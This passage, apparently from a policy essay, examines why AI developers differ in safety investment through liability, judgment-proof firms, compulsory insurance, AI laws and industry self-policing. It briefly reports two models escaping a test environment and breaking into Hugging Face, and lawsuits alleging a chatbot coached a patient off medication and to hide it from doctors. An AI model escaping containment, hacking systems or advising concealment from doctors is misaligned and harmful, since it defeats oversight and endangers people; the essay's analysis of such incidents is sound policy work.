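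A legal duty to the public may also last only as long as the owners want it. In April 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation with a stated purpose of helping society and the environment. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, but still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

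## Whether the firm would pay for the harm it causes

A court can make a firm pay the people it harms, even if its owners don't care about them. Managers who expect this have a financial reason to prevent the harm. But the prospect of being sued does little to deter a firm that can't pay, that is outside the reach of the victims' courts, or that nobody can connect to the harm. AI developers differ in how much they could pay and how easily victims could sue them, so liability might explain part of why their safety practices differ.

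### How liability makes firms careful

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its activity causes, however careful it was. In the model above, s, the firm's share of the harm, is then 1, so the firm spends as much on safety as society would want. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it fell short of due care, the level of precaution the court expects. If due care means spending $150 million on safety, a firm that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, but one that spends less may have to pay for all the harm.

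Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts tend to judge due care by comparing a firm with the best practice in its industry. This puts more pressure on laggards than on leaders, because a victim's lawyer can easily point to a test that a developer skipped and all its rivals ran, while a developer that already tests more than its rivals gains little legal protection from further testing. A negligence rule could therefore narrow the gap between developers and still leave all of them investing less in safety than society would want.

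### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this changes behaviour. In his simplest example, someone with $30,000 causes an accident and owes $100,000. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no reason to be careful.

A judgment-proof firm may also take up an activity it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. An AI developer in the same position might release a model that it should not release, however much it tests the model.

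The table applies Shavell's analysis to the accident in the earlier model, which does $10 billion of harm. It shows, in millions of dollars, how much a firm would spend on safety under each rule if safety spending carried no extra cost.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability | Negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $2 billion | 69 | 69 |
| $5 billion | 115 | 150 |
| $10 billion | 150 | 150 |

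Under strict liability, safety spending rises gradually with the firm's assets. Under the negligence rule, it jumps to the full $150 million once the firm has about $3.7 billion, because taking due care frees the firm from liability instead of only making an accident less likely. A firm can therefore be too poor to pay for an accident and still take due care. This depends on courts knowing what due care is, which is difficult when AI developers disagree about it.

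Shavell's model counts only a firm's current assets. Trout points out that a bankrupt firm also loses its future profits, which may be worth far more. A young AI developer with few assets but excellent prospects should therefore be more careful than the table suggests, although this doesn't apply to a failing developer, which has no such prospects to lose.

### When Texas made drillers buy insurance

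Oil and gas drilling in Texas is an unusually good test of Shavell's argument because thousands of small drillers could do more damage than they could pay for. A state law passed in June 2001 required drillers to buy insurance or post a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay for the clean-up if the driller does not. From March 2002, each driller had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence.

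*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers based their prices on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A poor driller with a bad record therefore faced the highest price.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure what happened next. The table gives the main changes, mostly from the paper's online appendix. The smallest 80 percent of firms each took in less than about $1 million a year. An orphan well is one that a driller abandons without sealing, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas.

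| Outcome | All firms | Smallest 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of water protection rules | −25% | −33% |
| Orphan wells per lease, left by firms that closed | −65% | −76% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% | Not measured separately |

Before the law, the smaller firms broke the water rules about three times as often as the industry as a whole, as Shavell's argument predicts. The largest drillers' violations did not change meaningfully after the insurance rule took effect, because these firms already had enough money to pay for most accidents.

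Part of the improvement came from firms closing. Among the smallest fifth of drillers, 28 percent left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7 percent. The American Economic Association reports that the small drillers that left were those with the worst environmental records.

Small drillers that stayed cut their output by about 5 percent once the insurance requirement applied to them. Boomhower found no measurable drop when small drillers renewed their licences in other years, which suggests that the requirement caused the cut. Most production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. About 13 percent of the more productive leases held by the smallest 60 percent of firms changed hands that year, compared with about 4 percent in a normal year. Some high-cost drilling stopped, and Boomhower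 suggests that this drilling may have done more harm than good.

The figures for violations compare Texas before and after the law, so something else in 2001 could have contributed. Boomhower found that the other drilling rules Texas changed around that time were mostly procedural. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts from about two-thirds to 51 percent, with a wide margin of error, but hardly changes the fall in orphan wells. The main result looks solid, though nobody can say exactly how much of it came from drillers becoming more careful and how much from careless drillers leaving.

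### Selling old wells to weaker firms

A rich firm can also avoid paying for harm by selling its source to a poor one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied this using records of hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells. An owner must eventually plug, or seal, a well to stop it from leaking methane and polluting groundwater. This typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). An old well may be worth less than the cost of plugging it. A small buyer may still want the well, because the buyer can collect the remaining revenue and then go bankrupt without plugging it.

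The data cover California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year, 8 percent of wells changed operator. Low-revenue wells were more likely than others to change hands, especially to firms with lower revenue. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that one small firm sold to another were the least likely to be plugged, at roughly 13 points below a large firm's unsold wells.

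There is little sign that these sales put the wells to much better use, since wells that changed hands produced about as much overall as wells that did not. The sales may still have an innocent explanation, because a small firm with low costs can sometimes keep an old well profitable for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production, though they produced less.

Texas required bonds for the last two decades of this period, so requiring bonds evidently does not solve the problem by itself. The University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* reports that states often require bonds too small to make firms plug their wells. In Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommends requiring large enough bonds from the start of a well's life. By the time a well is nearly worthless, its owner has little reason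 to pay for a bond and may no longer be able to afford one.

An AI developer could do something similar by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with little money, or by licensing it to a small company. Courts normally treat a subsidiary as a separate company, though they sometimes make the parent pay. Shavell lists wider use of this power as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem. This remedy works best where the parent can control the subsidiary.

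### Medium harms and the largest harms

How much a firm's wealth matters depends on the size of the harm. The table shows what share of the damage two firms could pay, one with $50 billion in assets and one with $2 trillion.

| Harm | Firm with $50 billion | Firm with $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | 20% |

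Both firms could pay for $20 billion of harm, so liability gives them the same reason to prevent it. The poorer firm can't pay more than $50 billion, so as the harm grows from there to $2 trillion, the richer firm has increasingly more to lose. Above $2 trillion, which is the most the richer firm can pay, it still has 40 times as much at stake, but neither firm has a financial reason to guard against a $10 trillion disaster more carefully than a $2 trillion one. Neither would pay anything for a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

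The right-hand column also probably overstates how much victims could collect. According to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, and only their stock market values reached the trillions. A market value mostly reflects expected profits, and an AI catastrophe would destroy many of those, so victims would probably collect much less than the firm's market value the day before the catastrophe.

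### What AI developers have to lose

Trout asked whether each developer could survive a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, the large listed companies easily could, but Mistral, with yearly revenue of about $30 million, probably could not. Trout thought such a bill might also bankrupt Anthropic, but considered xAI at less risk of bankruptcy because Elon Musk's fortune backed it.

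With the proceeds of its share sale, Anthropic's funds have since reached about $212 billion, more than ten times the bill in Trout's test. But if Anthropic went bankrupt, the computing suppliers to which it has promised far larger sums would compete with victims for whatever was left.

Ability to pay, like profits and cash, does not explain why Anthropic has a better safety grade than Meta, which could have paid much more throughout this period. Trout doubts that wealth has much influence even on a single developer. Trout's intuition is that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Mistral's low grade fits the judgment-proof argument better, but a small company has other reasons to do less safety work.

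A rich developer can also be judgment-proof towards people in another country if their courts can't reach its assets. Foreign victims can sue American developers where the developers' assets are. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California court (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*), and so did the parents of a Chinese woman (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An American suing DeepSeek would have a harder time, because the company's assets are mostly in China and American judgments are difficult to enforce there.

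Releasing a model's weights also weakens liability. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and Meta have all released models that anyone can download. The developer can't monitor how people use such a model or recall it if it proves dangerous. If someone else removed the safeguards before the harm occurred, the developer has a good argument that it was not at fault. And if victims can identify the developer in only one case out of five, it expects to pay for a fifth of the harm, just as if it had only enough money to cover that share.

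Contracts can move risk from a developer to its customers. A business customer might accept a low cap on what it can claim, or promise to cover the developer's costs if somebody else sues. Neither clause binds an injured outsider, who never signed the contract. A customer's promise to cover the costs is also worthless if the customer can't pay. However, Trout reports that an AI developer practically has to carry general liability and cyber insurance before other large firms will do business with it.

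### Lawsuits over harm from AI

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled with state governments in August over teenagers' use of social media. Private plaintiffs filed five complaints against OpenAI at about the same time.

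Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three of them in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that the company's GPT-4o model drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). No court has yet tested these accusations, and such cases can take years to reach trial.

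Some earlier cases have settled. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle claims by several families, including that of a Florida mother who had sued over her son's suicide. A settlement costs the company money but doesn't establish what the law requires, so other developers learn little from it about what counts as due care.

OpenAI can afford to pay damages for harms of this size. At its third-quarter rate, an award of $10 million would equal a little over two hours' revenue, and a thousand such awards would equal a whole quarter's. Liability for individual deaths will be a strong incentive only if plaintiffs win often. The states' cases could matter more, because a state can also ask a court to order changes in how a company operates.

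There are signs that lawsuits change safety practice. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week and introduced them at the end of September. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after it was sued in Florida.

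The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused these changes, because journalists and lawmakers were pressing both companies at the same time. A better test would compare the two companies with similar chatbot companies that nobody had sued. Both changes also concern the particular harm the plaintiffs complained of. A lawsuit over a suicide gives a developer no new reason to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

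### The case for compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that if the law requires firms to insure fully, and insurers can see how careful each firm is, firms take the right amount of care however poor they are. Each firm pays for its risk through its yearly premium, which it can lower by becoming safer.

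Insurance premiums could be large enough to matter to a developer. For a new and catastrophic risk, Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10 percent of the maximum payout each year, if they agree to cover it at all. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost more than $2 billion a year. A developer whose safety work persuaded the insurer to cut the premium by a quarter would save more than $500 million a year, whether or not an accident happened.

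Compulsory insurance would make the most difference to small developers. A developer with $1 billion in assets could pay only 5 percent of a $20 billion bill from its own money, but could pay all of it with $20 billion of insurance. Anthropic could already pay that bill without insurance. For a $1 trillion disaster, the same policy would make little difference, raising the share the small developer could pay from 0.1 to 2.1 percent.

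Trout therefore sees other advantages as more important for the largest developers. An insurer that covered several of them could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund for its rivals' benefit, and could moderate the judgement of overconfident founders. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. Trout also cites a study of drivers who let their car insurer monitor their driving in the hope of a discount. They were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer.

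The record on pollution is more mixed. In the research that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer. An insurer that could face a ruinous claim has good reason to check its customers before an accident, whereas one that faces only small claims can wait and raise its prices afterward.

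### How compulsory insurance could fail

Insurance makes firms less careful if the insurer can't tell a careful customer from a careless one. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm then takes no care, because the insurer pays for its accidents and its premium is the same however careless it is. He gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy. Without the policy, the utility might pay for extra inspections and staff training because it would at least risk losing its own $200 million, but with the policy it saves that money.

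Insurers would have serious difficulty judging how safe an AI developer is. They can check whether it has a safety framework or hires outside testers, but would find it much harder to check whether the tests are any good. Texas insurers could look up a driller's past violations, whereas insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

A badly written law could also leave the most dangerous risks uninsured. Trout describes one that makes a wide range of AI companies each buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude whatever they like. Insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete to cover routine mistakes. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own, and their incentives would not change. Trout would instead require a few major developers to buy a large amount of cover for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, preferably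 from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would also ban captives that serve a single company.

Even with a well-written law, an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help companies keep damaging information about security failures out of court. Strict liability would give insurers less to dispute. A negligence rule could give a single industry-wide insurer a reason to resist better safety methods, since a higher industry standard would make more of its customers liable. Insurance is also less effective at preventing harm that appears decades later. People who inhaled asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued long afterwards, when higher premiums could no longer change what the firms had done.

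Insurance requirements can also drive out firms with few assets whose activities are worth the risk, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In Texas this was a minor concern, because the firms that left had the worst records and larger ones took over most of their production. But a premium of $2 billion a year would put a small AI developer out of business even if it were careful.

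Insurers have so far been moving away from AI risk. In late 2025, according to Trout, brokers still expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen by then, such as false answers and copyright violations, mainly because the policies did not mention AI. But more insurers were adding AI exclusions, and nearly all policies already excluded critical infrastructure failure, nuclear or radiological harm and warlike acts, which include many of the worst cases. Insurers also refused to cover the first nuclear power plants, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases insurers returned only after the government stepped in, and Trout expects that covering AI catastrophes would also require government intervention.

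## What the law requires and who enforces it

Victims can sue only after something has gone wrong, but a regulator can require precautions in advance and punish a firm that skips them, even if nobody gets hurt. The European Union, China and three American states now have rules for developers of general-purpose AI. If law explains the gaps in safety practice, developers under the same law should behave similarly, and a developer should change its behaviour when a new rule starts to apply to it.

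### Three possible effects of a safety rule

A rule can bring the least careful firms up to a minimum standard. It can also improve every firm's paperwork without changing what firms actually do, or burden small firms more than large ones. The table shows these effects for developers A and B from the earlier model. In the last row, compliance costs each developer $10 million, and B, which is short of money, takes it from its safety budget.

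| Effect of the rule | A's safety work ($ million) | A's accident risk | B's safety work ($ million) | B's accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 69 | 2.5% | 35 | 5.0% |
| Sets a minimum of $50 million | 69 | 2.5% | 50 | 3.7% |
| Improves documents only | 69 | 2.5% | 35 | 5.0% |
| Burdens the poorer firm | 69 | 2.5% | 25 | 6.1% |

An index based on published documents would show the gap closing even if only the documents improved, so researchers need other evidence. If a rule sets an effective minimum, B should test for longer, hire more safety staff or have fewer incidents once the rule applies, while A hardly changes. If only the paperwork improves, those measures should not change. If the rule mainly burdens small firms, researchers should see some of them leave the market, withdraw products from the region or move engineers from safety work to compliance.

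### Inspections and publicity in American workplaces

Workplace safety offers much better evidence on enforcement than AI does, because inspectors visit thousands of workplaces and employers have to record injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces that California's regulator chose at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Random choice matters because inspectors often go where accidents have just happened, and injuries there would probably fall back towards normal even without an inspection.

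The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries than the others and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. If employers had just stopped reporting minor injuries, the number of reported injuries would have fallen by more than the cost, so concealment probably doesn't explain the result. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on sales, credit ratings, jobs or wages, and no sign that inspections put employers out of business.

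Inspections therefore help and seem to cost employers little, but their effect is modest. A 9 percent reduction would lower developer B's accident risk from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent, still far above A's 2.5 percent.

Publicity may have a larger effect. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA did this for fines of at least $40,000 and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violation itself.

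After OSHA issued a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The evidence suggests that employers complied to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect today.

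AI developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers who can easily move to a rival, so bad publicity could influence developers much as OSHA's press releases influenced employers. But those releases named the employer and reported what inspectors had found. Publicity about AI developers will be less effective if nobody inspects them or if the regulator keeps their names secret. California's AI law provides for a yearly public report on serious incidents, but the report only gives combined, anonymous information.

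### What developers must now do

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers foreign developers that sell in Europe as well as European ones. The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary guidelines, but a developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code's safety and security chapter requires developers to set measurable limits on acceptable risk and always consider four dangers: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

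California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen explains that these companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and may not make materially false statements about these risks or whether they follow their framework. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

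New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
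| Models with the strictest duties | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus smaller ones the regulator selects | Above 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California |
| Revenue needed for the fullest duties | None | $500 million a year | Similar to California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
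| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows. OpenAI takes in about $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the EU could fine it up to $1.2 billion. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

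All three American laws let developers choose most of their own precautions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can satisfy such a law with weak safeguards. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

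China's binding rules mostly concern content. Under measures adopted in 2023, providers must remove unlawful AI-generated material, correct the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media have similar requirements. China's national risk management standard covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. Shanghai and Shenzhen require advance assessments of high-risk systems, though the Future of Life Institute says these local rules do not directly apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

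### Who has enforced the rules so far

The EU's AI Office gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

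The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), though Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*) dates them to 1 September. More than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright (Mills 2026). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is no public record of a fine so far.

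California has been less active, with no publicly known enforcement case under SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state instead relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. ARI campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the lack of known cases makes its criticism plausible.

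OpenAI confirmed that two of its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply. This is probably because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model counts only if it materially raises such a risk.

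European officials also lacked early information. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A regulator that depends on voluntary disclosure will know least about the least open developers, which may be the ones that most need checking.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded in September by ordering state agencies to recommend rules on independent checks, auditors based inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns. Under current California law, audits are optional for developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside checks from their bills before the bills became law.

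Illinois's audits could therefore matter well beyond Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. This would extend the audits' benefits but make those benefits harder to measure, because researchers would have no similar developers without audits to compare them with.

The federal government may yet override the state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace such laws with a lighter national framework. Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether the order would affect the state laws on advanced AI, according to KPMG (2026).

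Some members of Congress want stricter federal rules instead. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI safety board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Under the bill, the fine for a four-day violation could reach $1 million, the maximum under SB 53.

The strongest action by an American regulator in 2026 relied on export controls rather than a safety law. In June, the federal government used them to block non-citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It acted because the models were unusually powerful, though Anthropic had the best safety grade of any developer. Such enforcement may protect the public, but it doesn't reduce relative underinvestment in safety, because a careless developer with a weaker model escapes it.

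### Whether the laws changed what developers do

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The table is current to June 2026, when the institute finished gathering evidence.

| Developer | Signed the EU Code | Latest safety framework | Includes harmful manipulation |
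|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of it | April 2026, plus a legal compliance framework last updated in March | In the compliance framework |
| OpenAI | All of it | April 2025 | No |
| Google DeepMind | All of it | April 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Declined | April 2026 | No |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | August 2025 | No |
| Mistral | All of it | None published | – |

The three Chinese developers have taken no public position on the Code.

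OpenAI and xAI published their new frameworks before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, which suggests that American state laws did not produce all of the new frameworks. xAI published its framework less than three weeks after the EU's duties began, so European rules are a likelier influence on it.

Harmful manipulation is a more specific clue to the Code's influence, because the EU Code requires developers to consider it while the American state laws focus on other dangers. Of the three companies that updated their frameworks in 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Code and include manipulation, while Meta refused to sign and leaves it out. We would expect this pattern if the Code changed what signatories wrote. But three companies are a very small sample, and xAI's framework also omits manipulation even though xAI signed the relevant chapter.

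The law's effect on a single developer is clearest in Anthropic's two documents. Its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary and focuses on the most extreme dangers. The company first published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and updated it in March 2026. The updated version uses the legal thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also covers cyberattacks and manipulation, and explains how staff should classify incidents and report them within each legal deadline. It applies mainly to models Anthropic has released, but also covers some internal uses.

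The law seems to have given Anthropic new written duties and a reporting procedure, which can change what happens on the day of an accident. But neither is evidence that Anthropic tests its models for longer or spends more on safety.

Meta also changed after the rules arrived. Its April 2026 framework covers catastrophic risks in more detail than its July 2025 version and promises to publish a description of how each advanced model should behave. Its rank in the AI Safety Index rose from sixth to fourth. But Meta had replaced its AI leaders in 2025, which the Future of Life Institute links to the company's growing attention to catastrophic risk. Nobody can tell from one company how much of the improvement came from new leaders and how much from new laws.

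The reviewers found all five frameworks weakly binding. Few contain numerical limits. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and xAI's names nobody with authority to decide. SB 53 permits much of this because it requires companies to describe their thresholds but lets them choose those thresholds. The EU Code is more demanding on paper, so the AI Office could ask signatories why their limits are so vague.

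A law like SB 53, which holds companies to their own promises, also gives them a reason to promise less. In February 2026, a month after it took effect, Anthropic replaced several binding commitments in its main framework with recommendations for the whole industry. The timing is consistent with that incentive but isn't strong evidence for it, because other developers had also weakened their promises, and some cited their competitors as the reason.

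### Developers under the same law

Differences in law cannot explain most of the gap among American developers. SB 53 covers all five American companies in the AI Safety Index, yet the gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly as wide as the gap between the index's highest and lowest scorers. The five companies' grades for safety frameworks, which SB 53 regulates most directly, range from B- to D.

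The three Chinese developers are also subject to the same national rules, but Z.ai's overall score was nearly twice DeepSeek's, and Z.ai did better on current harms.

The EU Act applies to every company that sells in Europe, so a company's home country is a poor guide to the law it faces. Signing the Code is only loosely related to safety grades. Meta declined to sign and scored well above Mistral, which signed all of it.

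This comparison is weak evidence of what serious enforcement might achieve, because the index's evidence ends in June 2026, two months before the EU could fine anyone. Mistral and xAI both accepted the Code's safety chapter and have failing grades, so they have the most to change if the AI Office insists on compliance. If it does, their next grades for frameworks will probably improve, but longer outside testing or fewer harmful incidents would be better evidence that the office had changed their practice.

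There are far too few large AI developers for researchers to copy Johnson's method and compare those just above SB 53's revenue threshold with those just below it.

### Whether large firms use safety rules against small ones

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that some large companies exaggerate the existential risks of AI to win regulations that would entrench their market power. The economics of his argument are sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A compliance department costing $10 million a year would take 0.025 percent of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a third of Mistral's revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025.

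Some lobbying fits Mensch's description. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Illinois's law, and gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law and wants it to be the basis of a national standard.

But large developers have more often opposed safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Trade groups that represent Google opposed SB 53, and one that includes both Google and Meta opposed the Illinois law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found a political group that campaigns against what it calls burdensome regulation. The group has raised more than $125 million, over six times Anthropic's donation. If these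 rules mainly protected large companies, we would expect more large companies to support them.

The American laws also exempt small developers from their most extensive duties, which removes much of the burden that Mensch describes. His objection is stronger in Europe, where the Act's safety duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, which was more than half of Mistral's yearly revenue in mid-2025, although the Commission can impose a smaller fine.

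Even among large companies, compliance costs vary. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law largely mirror what the industry already did. Anthropic can comply with them cheaply, while xAI has more to change. This may give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but any minimum standard that narrows the safety gap between companies will cost those that are behind more.

In Texas drilling and the airlines, safety problems were concentrated in smaller firms. If AI follows the same pattern, a revenue threshold that spares small developers heavy compliance costs also exempts some of those most likely to underinvest in safety. A law could instead apply the same safety standard to every developer of a dangerous model and help small ones pay for the tests.

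## Whether peers can discipline the worst performers in nuclear power and chemicals

Firms that use a technology usually know more about it than regulators do. They also have a reason to care about their rivals' safety, because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's accident. AI developers already have an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but American nuclear operators and chemical companies, which each began policing themselves after a disaster, have a much longer record of doing so.

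### How nuclear operators grade each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. By December, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

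The utilities feared for their whole industry. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that one bad accident could lead to the closure of every reactor, because electricity can come from other sources.

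The most detailed description of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on preparation and review. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. INPO paid its staff as much as the industry did, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

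INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5, which triggers a shutdown. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and shows them all the grades. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the problem at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. When the commission reported, about 40 percent of sites had a 1 and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

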